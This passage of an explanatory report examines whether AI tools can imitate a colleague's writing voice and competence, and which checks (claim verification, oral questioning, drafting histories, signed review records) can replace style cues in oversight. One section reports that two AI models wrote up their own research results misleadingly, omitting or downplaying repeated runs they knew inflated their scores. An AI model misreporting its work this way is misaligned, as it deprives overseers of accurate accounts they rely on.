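Several of the mistakes that exposed the models, such as changing the subject in reply to a question or failing to react to an insult, can only happen in a conversation. Readers can't test a report by asking it about last night's game, though they can question the person who submitted it. The prompted models' worst fault in chats was sounding polished and professional, which would hardly stand out in a report.

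A twelve-page report gives a reader far more material than a three-minute chat. A model may repeat an exaggerated habit often enough to make it obvious. It also has more chances to get something wrong that the supposed author would know, though such errors reflect competence more than voice.

The people who judged emails and chats were also watching for fakes, so they probably doubted genuine messages much more often than people doing ordinary office work would.

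For workplace writing, the most important results are those for the method employees are likely to use. Fine-tuning was cheap in all the experiments that reported its cost, but it takes some technical skill, and an employee in a hurry is more likely to paste a few old reports into a chatbot. The evidence on whether that works is mixed. Participants in the chat study usually caught the imitations, and trained readers rejected them in fiction, but untrained readers did not. The three-way game was inconclusive, even though its prompt was far more elaborate than anything most employees would write.

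Few people would lack the amount of text needed. The email assistant did nearly as well with 75 emails as with most of an author's archive, and in the fiction study, authors with more text to train on were no easier to imitate. But the fiction authors had all published whole books, and nobody appears to have tried fine-tuning on a dozen workplace reports.

The human tests used models even older than the six that Gupta and Ishihara tested with software, so current models' imitations are probably harder to spot than these results suggest.

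No published study appears to have asked people to judge 2026 models' imitations of a colleague's reports or emails. The nearest experiments each lack something essential:

- *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) used workplace emails and recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But everyone with the same assignment saw the same generic draft, so the models were not imitating anyone.
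- *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) did test imitation, by asking 15 postgraduates which of two Twitter replies sounded more like the original speaker. They were fairly evenly split when the model had seen the real conversation, but not when it had seen a paraphrase without the speaker's informal style. They had only that conversation to go by and did not know the speaker.

### Products that write in a user's style

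Employees may soon not need to collect writing samples, because the assistant in their email program already has access to everything they have sent. According to *Need or Reputation?* (2026), people already use Gemini in Gmail and agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to draft and rephrase sensitive business messages. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. They found it laborious to gather messages from six platforms for their experiment, and a plugin like this removes much of that work.

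Neither source describes how closely these products match a user's style, and a product can have access to someone's messages without imitating how they write. Some tools are designed to imitate a user's style. Nicolicioiu and colleagues released their email assistant as free software in 2024, with an extension that adds it to Gmail, and noted that services such as Gemini already offered ways to personalize text. No one seems to have published an independent test of how convincing a user's colleagues find such features.

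If style matching became a standard feature, employees would get drafts in their own voice without asking, whether they checked every figure or none. Fewer drafts would sound wrong, so managers would raise fewer false alarms about careful people who use AI, but they would also have less reason to question an unchecked report.

Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that a product could occasionally ask a user's friend to guess whether the user or the AI wrote a message. They intend this to show when the imitation is outdated and needs newer samples. The guesses would also provide the first large-scale measurements of how often people recognize a familiar voice. However, a company that used the guesses to improve its imitations would be training its product to fool the people most able to detect them.

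## Imitating a writer's level of competence

A report can sound exactly like the colleague and still use a method she has never learned. A model can imitate her phrasing from samples of her writing, but the samples don't restrict it to methods she knows. Competence is therefore a separate cue from voice, and staff in the Australian survey cited it most often when they suspected outsourced work.

Language proficiency is command of the language, including grammar and range of vocabulary. Subject knowledge covers the facts, methods and sources that a person can use. The two don't always go together. An engineer writing in her second language may make grammar mistakes in a technically excellent report, while a new recruit may write fluently but describe the wrong kind of pump. People also tend to repeat typical mistakes that come from things they half understand.

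To match a writer's level of competence, a model has to leave out much of the information it could provide and make the kinds of mistakes the writer would. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "competence paradox". Most of the evidence comes from education, where researchers want simulated students for training teachers and testing exam questions.

### Pupils who know too much

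In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) had six models take reading tests as Norwegian fifth-graders and compared the results with almost 72,000 answers from 2,359 real pupils in grades 4 to 6. They prompted the models to give the answers of a typical 10- or 11-year-old and told them that the student "may not always answer correctly". The real pupils in the comparison group averaged 68.7%, while the models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the more capable of the two Gemini models, was further from the pupils than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Even random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did.

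Balog and Bakken then restricted the models' memory. Each model read a text, wrote down at most four facts, and answered the questions from those facts alone. This brought Flash-Lite within 3.1 percentage points of the pupils' average and GPT-5.4 within 12.9. But the questions the models got wrong were often not the ones the children found hard. The correlation in question difficulty was 0.90 between two halves of the real pupils, but only 0.30 between the pupils and Flash-Lite with restricted memory.

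Other kinds of persona have the same problem. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), models played examinees of low, average and high proficiency. Their scores did not consistently follow the assigned levels, and highly capable models were especially bad at suppressing what they knew. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models struggle to "unknow" things that a person of a given age or education would not know.

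Simulated groups can be more realistic than simulated individuals. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models simulated classes of 300 students at four skill levels, and the share of each class that answered a question correctly had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.78 with real students' results. That may be good enough for a test designer who wants to know which questions are hard, but a manager has to compare a report with one person.

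### Mistakes on request

Newer models are very good at making a particular mistake when the prompt describes it. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) tested 13 models on 60 questions about what a short program would do. Each question came with a misconception to adopt, such as the belief that a program always checks both halves of an "and" condition. Claude Opus 5 chose the answer that fit the misconception 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%, compared with 38.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, a small older model.

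Models trained specifically to write code were worse at imitating a misconception. Qwen3-Coder 30B followed the misconception in 45% of cases, against 86.7% for the general model of the same size. In its reasoning, the coding model would start from the misconception and then switch to solving the problem correctly. The test was easier than writing a flawed report, because the mistaken answer was always among the options.

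Keeping up a misconception is harder for models in conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 practice sessions between teachers and simulated pupils, each of whom had a written profile of what the child knew and misunderstood. The researchers chose only sessions in which the model had broken its profile at least once, so the study can't show how often this happens overall. In 66.9% of the lapses in the subtraction sessions, the pupil showed knowledge or used a procedure that the child was supposed to lack. Another 12.4% showed too much self-awareness, such as a pupil recognizing a misconception that it was meant to keep.

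The researchers then gave several models the teachers' questions that had led to lapses. GPT-5.3, which had played the original pupil, broke the subtraction profile 61.7% of the time when it saw only the question and 88.3% when it also saw the earlier conversation. More capable models generally did better, but telling GPT-5.5 to reason harder made it slightly worse in conversations.

Balog and Bakken found that capability had the opposite effect, probably because their prompt was so vague. Yeltekin and Xu and colleagues told the models exactly what the learner got wrong, and more capable models are better at following detailed instructions. Asking for a typical fifth-grader leaves the model to work out what such a child would get wrong. An employee who wants a report written at her own level has a similar problem, because she would have to list what she doesn't know.

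Mistakes invented by AI can still look convincing. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models for programs that would run but contain one logical error. Two of the researchers then judged 205 programs by students and 196 by Claude Sonnet 4 without knowing the source of each. They took 83.7% of the AI programs for student work. The paper doesn't report how often they recognised student programs as student work, so this figure could partly reflect a tendency to answer "student".

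The AI errors were tidier than the students'. Faulty conditions, such as a wrong "if" test, made up 46.4% of the AI errors and 24.9% of the students'. Errors that fit none of the named categories, including programs with several faults, made up 7.1% of the AI errors and 28.3% of the students'. Keramati and colleagues compare the model to an "idealized novice". Their instruction to the model to include exactly one error explains part of the difference, but someone disguising a report would probably also ask for a few simple mistakes. Newer models were not always more realistic. Programs by GPT-5 were much further from any real student's program than those by Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o.

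### Imperfect English

The mismatch in language proficiency appears even if nobody asks the model to write at a particular level. According to *Lost in Translation* (2026), models tend to match the vocabulary and organization of a user's prompt but mostly don't reproduce its grammar mistakes. A colleague who leaves out "a" and "the" will therefore get a draft that includes them, though its vocabulary may be as plain as her own.

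A writer could ask the model to write at her level, but it might make too many errors or too few. *SWIM* (2026) compared ways of generating student essays of a set quality. Prompted models imitated weak writers by adding surface errors, and their essays were far too long, with a median of 304 words. Models trained on student essays wrote about half as much, close to the real length, and came closer to the students' sentence structure. However, they made unrealistically few grammar and spelling mistakes.

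Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, trained a small open model to imitate learners' writing, using essays in which every error was marked and corrected. The model's essays had broadly the right mix of errors, but generally fewer per 100 words than real learners' essays. The gap narrowed at higher levels of English, and in one collection it almost disappeared at the top level. The weakest writers' English therefore seems hardest to imitate, and their readers would also most easily notice a draft with few errors.

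### One person's mistakes

A model can also train on the record of a single person. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, first trained a small model on many learners in a subject and then trained a separate copy on each of 60 individuals. They compared these copies with GPT-5.4, which had each person's profile in its prompt:

| Learners | What the model had to match | GPT-5.4, prompted | Small model, trained on the person |
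|---|---|---|---|
| 30 chess players | The player's next move | 23.2% | 51.5% |
| 15 learners of English | The rate and types of errors (score from 0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 15 math students | The answer the student chose | 61.2% | 63.8% |

Only the chess result is a large improvement, and most of it may not come from knowing the individual. Maia2, a chess program that predicts human moves from a player's rating, already predicted 45.4% of moves correctly. The English copies also learned from 73 records of each learner, while the chess copies had 1,000 of each player, and few employees have written that many reports.

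*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can imitate a writer's voice without matching the writer's level of competence. The study used about 2,000 online chats between math tutors and middle school students, and had models write the student's next message. Small models fine-tuned on the chats came much closer to the students' language than prompted models did, scoring about 0.74 against 0.55 to 0.60 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical. But when the real student made a mistake, the fine-tuned models made the same one only 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 1% to 3% for ordinary prompting. GPT-4.1 reached only 19% even with a summary of how the student had behaved in that chat.

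Nobody knows how high these scores could go, because a student might not make the same mistake twice. The models also learned from many students, so they learned how students write in general, and Scarlatos and colleagues note that the models adapted poorly to individuals. Still, the training improved the imitation of students' language far more than the imitation of their mistakes. Someone who fine-tunes a model on her old reports should probably expect the same.

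### Copying judgment

A report also contains judgments, such as which failures matter and whether to repair a pump or replace it. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether models can reproduce an individual's opinions and choices. They ran 19 studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, background, reasoning and preferences. They created a "digital twin" of each person by putting all of that person's answers into a model's prompt. Each person and their twin then answered the same new questions, producing 164 measures on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing news.

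To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between a person's answer and the model's by the length of the answer scale, and subtracted the result from 1. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and the model's, which measures how well the model captures differences between people:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
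| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The long record barely improved accuracy. A correlation of 0.20 is also weak. If answers follow bell curves, a twin with that correlation would rank two people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The twins varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 measures, and they tended to answer perfectly on questions with a correct answer. Like the simulated fifth-graders, they did too well, even with each person's reasoning test results to work from.

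The main results come from GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall. The results are weak partly because people's answers are hard to predict from a questionnaire. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29. Survey answers may also be a poor guide to decisions at work. A file of the colleague's old recommendations might predict her next one better, though this study didn't test that.

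Style is easier to copy than judgment, partly because it appears in every sentence. Three of a colleague's old reports might contain thousands of choices about wording but only three decisions about whether to replace a pump. A model could easily learn from them that she writes "swapped" for "replaced" without learning that she never recommends a new pump before checking the seals. A manager who knows how she usually decides might notice an uncharacteristic recommendation, even in a report that sounds like her.

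### A junior analyst's report

Suppose a company fits a new type of seal to 10 of its 20 pumps and records each pump's monthly downtime for a year. It asks a junior analyst whether the new seals reduce downtime. The only test he knows for comparing two averages is the t-test, and he has a chatbot write the report.

The chatbot chooses a linear mixed-effects model, an advanced method that accounts for how data from the same pump tends to be similar from month to month. It correctly finds no clear difference between the seals. The supervisor notices that the prose doesn't sound like the analyst's and that the analyst has never used such a method.

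He then pastes in some old reports and asks for the same text in his own style. If the imitation works, the voice cue disappears, but the method is still beyond him. The supervisor will notice this only if she reads the statistics and remembers what he knows. The mismatch could also have an innocent explanation, such as a recent course or help from a statistician.

Finally, he tells the chatbot to use a test he would know. It runs a t-test on all 240 monthly figures and concludes that the new seals clearly reduce downtime. The report now sounds like him and uses his usual method, but its conclusion is wrong.

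The t-test treats the figures as 240 independent pieces of evidence, although they come from only 20 pumps. Statisticians measure how far this overstates the evidence with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of months per pump and ρ is the correlation between two months' figures for the same pump. If ρ is 0.5, then D = 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5, so the 240 figures provide about as much information as 37 independent ones. Suppose the t-test gives a t-value of 3.0, which would arise by chance about three times in 1,000 if the seals made no difference. The correct value is 3.0 / √6.5 ≈ 1.2, which would arise by chance about one time in four.

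| Version | Sounds like the analyst | Uses a method he knows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default AI prose, advanced method | No | No | Correct |
| His voice, advanced method | Yes | No | Correct |
| His voice, t-test | Yes | Yes | Wrong |

A supervisor who relied on these cues would question the two sound versions and approve the faulty one. The analyst could also easily have chosen the t-test himself by mistake, so it looks like his own work, and he may not know enough to spot the error if he checks the draft. If the chatbot had made a different error, such as counting scheduled maintenance as downtime, all three versions would use the wrong figures, and neither the voice nor the method would reveal it.

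## What oversight loses and which checks can replace the cue

The junior analyst removed the voice cue by pasting in some old reports, and an email assistant that matches its user's style would remove it for everyone. To see what a reviewer would lose, suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 documents (100 with unverified AI content, 500 AI-drafted and checked, 400 human-written), AI tools now imitate their users so well that the reviewer notices a mismatch in only 10% of the AI-drafted documents, whether or not anyone checked them. People did better in the chat experiments, but they knew to expect imitations.

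| | Default AI style | Imitated style |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on unverified AI content | 60 | 10 |
| Flags on checked AI drafts | 200 | 50 |
| Flags on human-written documents | 20 | 20 |
| All flags | 280 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 21% | 12.5% |
| Misses | 40 | 90 |
| Unverified AI content among unflagged documents | 5.6% | 9.8% |

A flag now raises the chance that a document contains unverified AI content only from 10% to 12.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The absence of a mismatch is also less reassuring, because 90 of the 920 unflagged documents (9.8%) contain unverified AI content, compared with 10% of all documents. Managers may still relax when a report sounds like the colleague who sent it, although they now have almost no reason to.

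Anyone counting suspicious reports would see the number fall by more than two-thirds and could conclude that people had become more careful, even though just as many documents went unchecked.

Reviewers also lose cues within a document. *The Verification Bottleneck*, from the Northern California chapter of the American Medical Writers Association, covers a 2026 conference session by Joshua Kim on checking AI-drafted documents for drug regulators. Human writers hedge when they are unsure, and reviewers have learned to check those passages more closely. Models can sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. A model that imitated a writer's "probably" and "roughly" could be worse, because it might put them where the writer usually does instead of where the evidence is weak.

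### Who the cue still catches

Matching a style takes a little effort or the right software, so drafts that sound wrong will increasingly come from people who submit whatever a chatbot gives them. These people may also be less likely to check it. Suppose 400 of the 500 checked drafts and 50 of the 100 unchecked ones match their authors' style so well that the reviewer never notices them, and she notices the rest at the original rates. She then flags 30 unchecked AI drafts, 40 checked ones and 20 human-written documents.

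She now misses 70 unchecked documents instead of 40, but the cue seems more reliable because a third of her 90 flags are correct, up from 21%. Each time a flag leads her to unchecked work, she has more reason to trust the cue. She doesn't investigate the documents that sound right, so she never learns what she missed.

This selection effect is also unfair. If two people submit equally careless reports, the reviewer catches only the one whose software is worse at matching style. Once most products have style matching built in, a draft that sounds wrong may be a better sign of what software the author used than of how careful they were.

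### Why published tells wear out

Anyone who builds or uses an AI tool can read a published list of AI tells and adjust for it. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes Humanizer, a plug-in for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Wikipedia volunteers compiled a list of tells to help people find AI text, and Humanizer uses that list as instructions on what to avoid.

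The best-known marker words have already become less common. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in arXiv abstracts after March and April 2024, around the time researchers identified them as AI words. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers at a conference on human-computer interaction, found that "delve" peaked in 2024 and had declined by 2026. Authors may have started deleting such words, or newer models may have stopped producing them.

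A tell's likelihood ratio is its frequency in AI drafts divided by its frequency in human ones. A word that appears in 20% of AI drafts and 1% of human drafts has a ratio of 20, so finding it makes AI drafting much more likely. If a new model uses the word in 1% of its drafts, the ratio falls to 1 and the word is no longer evidence. If the model never uses it, the word is evidence of a human writer.

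Less conspicuous features seem to last longer, but readers rarely notice them. In the CHI papers, the shift to denser wording and a wider vocabulary did not reverse when the marker words became less common, perhaps because nobody was trying to hide it.

### Authorship and accuracy are different questions

A reviewer who can no longer rely on style has several other checks available. Some provide evidence about who wrote a document, and others about whether it is right:

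| Check | Evidence about who wrote it | Evidence about whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims and sources | Almost none | Strong, for the claims checked |
| Asking the author to explain it | Some | Some, mainly about reasoning |
| Drafting history | Some | Little, unless it records corrections |
| Disclosure of AI use | The author's word | Little, unless it describes the checking |
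| Signed record of checks | Almost none | As good as the checks it records |

An examiner certifying a student's own ability needs to know whether the student wrote the work, while the manager with the pump report mostly needs to know whether the figures are right.

### Checking claims and sources

The most direct check is to compare the report's figures with the pump logs and look up its sources. This works equally well on human and AI drafts, in any style. Its main drawback is the time it takes, and checking a small sample can easily miss a rare error. Zhao and colleagues found that made-up references usually appear in ones and twos among real ones. If one of 40 references is made up, a reviewer who looks up ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it.

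*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much labor checking references can take. The study's software searched for 2.2 million references from 56,381 computer science papers and flagged 2,530 (about 0.1%) that it could not match. A team of 16 people then took about a month to review the flagged references by hand and confirmed that 739, fewer than a third, were invalid.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong titles, wrong authors and sources they could not verify.

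| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

A flag from RefChecker was right less than half the time, even though almost a third of the references had problems. Its approvals were much more reliable, since 35 of the 36 references it accepted were sound. A reviewer could therefore use it to clear about half of the sound references and look up all the remaining references by hand. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document. Tools can also do much worse in real use. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2's score for spotting fake citations fell from 96% on generated test cases to 33% on real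 ones.

Publishers have started to act on made-up references. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers. But a real reference may still not support the claim attached to it, so somebody has to read the source.

Names and signatures can be fake too. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, Hopkins describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, where AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies, then contacted the transcriber, who had not produced or certified the documents. Even a careful rereading of the transcripts could not have established this.

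Medical writers who prepare documents for regulators face the same problem with very long reports. A writer who drafts a clinical study report learns along the way why certain numbers look odd, but someone who reviews an AI draft has to work this out from scratch. Kim recommends several changes:

- Drafts should show which source each statement came from, though a person must still check that it is the right source and supports the conclusion.
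- Reviewers should read sections that interpret clinical data much more closely than standard ones, such as the ethics section.
- Checklists should cover typical AI errors, such as misread source data and wrong definitions of what a trial measured.
- Different people should draft and verify.

These are recommendations from practice, and the account of the session includes no test of how many errors they catch.

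### When an AI has written up its own research

AI-written research reports can mislead even when most of their statements are accurate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a new way of training AI models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

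Their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The models' working notes show that they recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

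The Epoch AI researchers had to check every result themselves. The main problem was what the models had omitted, which a reader who looked only for false sentences could have missed. To find omissions, a reviewer needs the record of all the runs as well as the final write-up. Register mismatch would not have helped, because a write-up under a model's name has no human author whose earlier writing could serve as a baseline.

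### Asking the author to explain the work

A manager can also ask the author about the report. Universities do this with the viva voce, an oral examination that *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) describes as a longstanding Oxford method for testing the quality and authorship of written work. Most of the recent evidence comes from courses where students may use AI.

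In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) tried this on a whole operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. An AI examiner questioned 247 students about programs they had submitted. In each 16-minute session, students typed answers to three questions about specific lines of their code. One student's code looked strongly machine-generated, but the student explained it well and scored 92. Another could not explain a basic command in their own program and scored 69.

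In the exercise that the whole class took, students' scores for explaining their code had no detectable correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07) but a moderate correlation with their grades across the degree (0.42). The conversation therefore seems to measure something about the student that the code doesn't show. A good explanation also doesn't guarantee good work, so the junior analyst could explain his t-test well and still be wrong about the seals.

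No human examiner graded the same sessions, so nobody knows how closely the AI's scores match a human's. A single session is also an unreliable basis for a verdict. Students' scores on two different exercises correlated at only 0.31, close to the 0.34 that Sarne and colleagues cite for two short oral exams given by human staff in another course.

If someone can't explain their work, that doesn't prove an AI wrote it. Sarne and colleagues cite a study from before ChatGPT in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed automated tests struggled to explain their own code.

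*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes spoken exams tried at New York University after many students with polished project reports could not explain a single decision in them. Among survey respondents in the first group, 70% agreed that the exam tested their understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written one. One international student knew the material but struggled to express it in English under pressure. A manager could easily mistake that difficulty for ignorance, so colleagues writing in a second language should be able to answer in writing or take their time.

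Interviews may also encourage people to check their work beforehand. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming course for 96 students that allowed any use of AI but required a 15-minute interview after every weekly assignment, worth 70% of the assignment grade. Students pasted in more code than the previous year's class, which had not been allowed to use AI, but their exam scores were not significantly different. The instructor changed the lectures at the same time, so this result can't be attributed to the interviews alone.

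The money and time needed depend on who asks the questions. Sarne and colleagues paid at most $1.37 per session for the AI models, and estimate that human examiners would have spent about 146 hours on all 546 sessions. A manager checking one report needs only a few minutes. In *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers, one participant said that students who had done their own work answered within 30 seconds and knew where to look in their code, while the others spent the full ten minutes searching. This is one teacher's impression, but the manager could do something similar by asking his colleague which log a downtime figure came from. Another participant saved time by questioning only some students each week, without telling them in advance who would be chosen.

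Examiners should prepare their questions. *Validity and Reliability of SCOPE*, a study of oral exams in medical education, notes that examiners often disagree when such exams are unstructured, and that about two-thirds of the questions test simple recall. "Why did you leave out the March failures?" is a better question than "What is in section three?" because the colleague could answer the second after skimming the chatbot's draft.

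No published trial appears to have tested whether questioning employees reveals unchecked AI content in their reports.

### Drafting histories

Drafts and revision logs can show how a document developed. A file that grew over two weeks, with notes and abandoned passages, suggests that its author worked on it. *Designing AI-resilient assessment in higher education* treats such records as evidence of engagement but not proof of independent authorship, because people can fabricate them. For example, someone could retype a chatbot's draft over several days. An honest writer might also draft elsewhere and paste in the finished text, which would look suspicious.

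Histories are more useful when they record checking. In a classroom exercise described by Marina and colleagues, students submit their own text alongside an AI-corrected version, with comments on the AI's mistakes and on anything they are unsure about. A similar record at work might show that the colleague changed a downtime figure after consulting the March log.

Saving versions automatically takes little effort, but Kim warns that an audit trail detailed enough to be useful can take as long to review as the document itself. It may therefore be best to keep the history and open it only when there is a dispute. The history could also clear someone of a false accusation, which was why Wolkovich turned to her paper's version history.

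### Disclosure of AI use

Many journals ask authors to declare their use of AI. Zaki (2026), a linguist who also reviews and edits papers, argues in *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety* that the usual sentence about "language editing" gives readers very little information. Zaki wants authors to state which tool they used, for which task and at what stage, and how they checked the output. Reviewers would then judge the argument, evidence and method instead of guessing whether an AI was involved.

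The most important question is what the author checked. When most authors use AI, disclosing its use distinguishes few of them, but a reviewer can test a claim such as "I compared every figure with the logs."

A declaration takes almost no effort to write, and it is only as reliable as its author. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 86.7% said they verified AI-generated references, while 41.5% admitted copying ready-made reference entries without checking them. People also have a reason not to disclose AI use, since readers think less of a sender once they know an AI wrote the message. An organization that wants honest disclosures has to avoid punishing people for making them.

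### A signed record of what someone checked

Government bodies often list "human review" as a safeguard against AI errors. Hopkins, who has worked in policing and risk management in the UK public sector, argues that the phrase is too vague to count as one. It leaves out what the reviewer could see, how they were supposed to verify the document, and what happened to it afterwards.

In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found made-up authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. But the court received the uncorrected draft. A signed statement that someone had reviewed the document would have been true, but it would not have prevented this error.

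Hopkins therefore wants approval tied to a specific version. Software can do this with a file fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. For the pump report, a useful record would list each important figure, the log it came from, who compared the two and when. It would also include the fingerprint of the version the colleague approved.

A record like this makes someone responsible for each check. It also makes later checks faster, because the manager can go straight to the right page of the log. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend that conferences ask authors to attest that they have verified their references.

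A signed record can become a formality, as their survey suggests. If nobody looks at the logs, people in a hurry will learn to sign without checking. The manager can discourage this by picking a few entries at random and repeating the comparison. This finds wrong figures, but it won't reveal a skipped check if the figure happens to be right.

Checking takes time. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but leaves an experienced colleague with fifteen minutes of checking. That may still be worthwhile if the result is better, but the organization should count the checking time.

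### Style as a way to choose what to check first

Few organizations can check everything, and noticing that a report sounds odd takes no extra effort. One can therefore reasonably argue that reviewers should keep using style to decide where to start, even if it can't settle anything. The best evidence for this comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found more nonexistent references in papers with stronger signs of AI writing. Estimated AI use and the rate of such references were also correlated across arXiv's subfields, at 0.44. However, software measured these signs, and a reader's impression is probably a weaker guide.

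Flagging documents by style helps a reviewer much less when AI tools imitate their users. Suppose she has time to check 100 of the 1,000 documents thoroughly. If she picks them at random, she will find about 10 with unverified AI content. If she picks from the documents she flagged, she will find about 21 when drafts have the default AI style. When tools imitate their users, she will have only 80 flagged documents, so she can check those and 20 others, and will find about 12.

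Using style this way also makes sense only if a flag leads to a content check and carries no penalty. Otherwise, the people who already attract false alarms will suffer most. Even extra checks are a burden if they always fall on the same colleagues.

The reviewer should set aside some of her time to check a random sample of the documents that sound fine. She has no other way to find out how many flawed ones she is missing and whether the cue still works. If she finds errors about as often in these documents as in the ones she flagged, she can stop paying attention to style.

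Some features of the content are just as quick to notice. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that made-up references tend to list fewer authors than real ones. A classifier given only the text of each reference separated made-up references from real ones with an area under the curve of 0.88, or 0.83 on references from models not represented in its training data. Tool makers could adjust for this as they have for "delve", but a reviewer can still look up a suspicious reference to find out whether it exists.

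The harm an error could do is a better reason to check something than how it sounds. If the pump report recommends spending a large sum on new seals, the manager should check the figures behind it first, even if every sentence sounds like his colleague.
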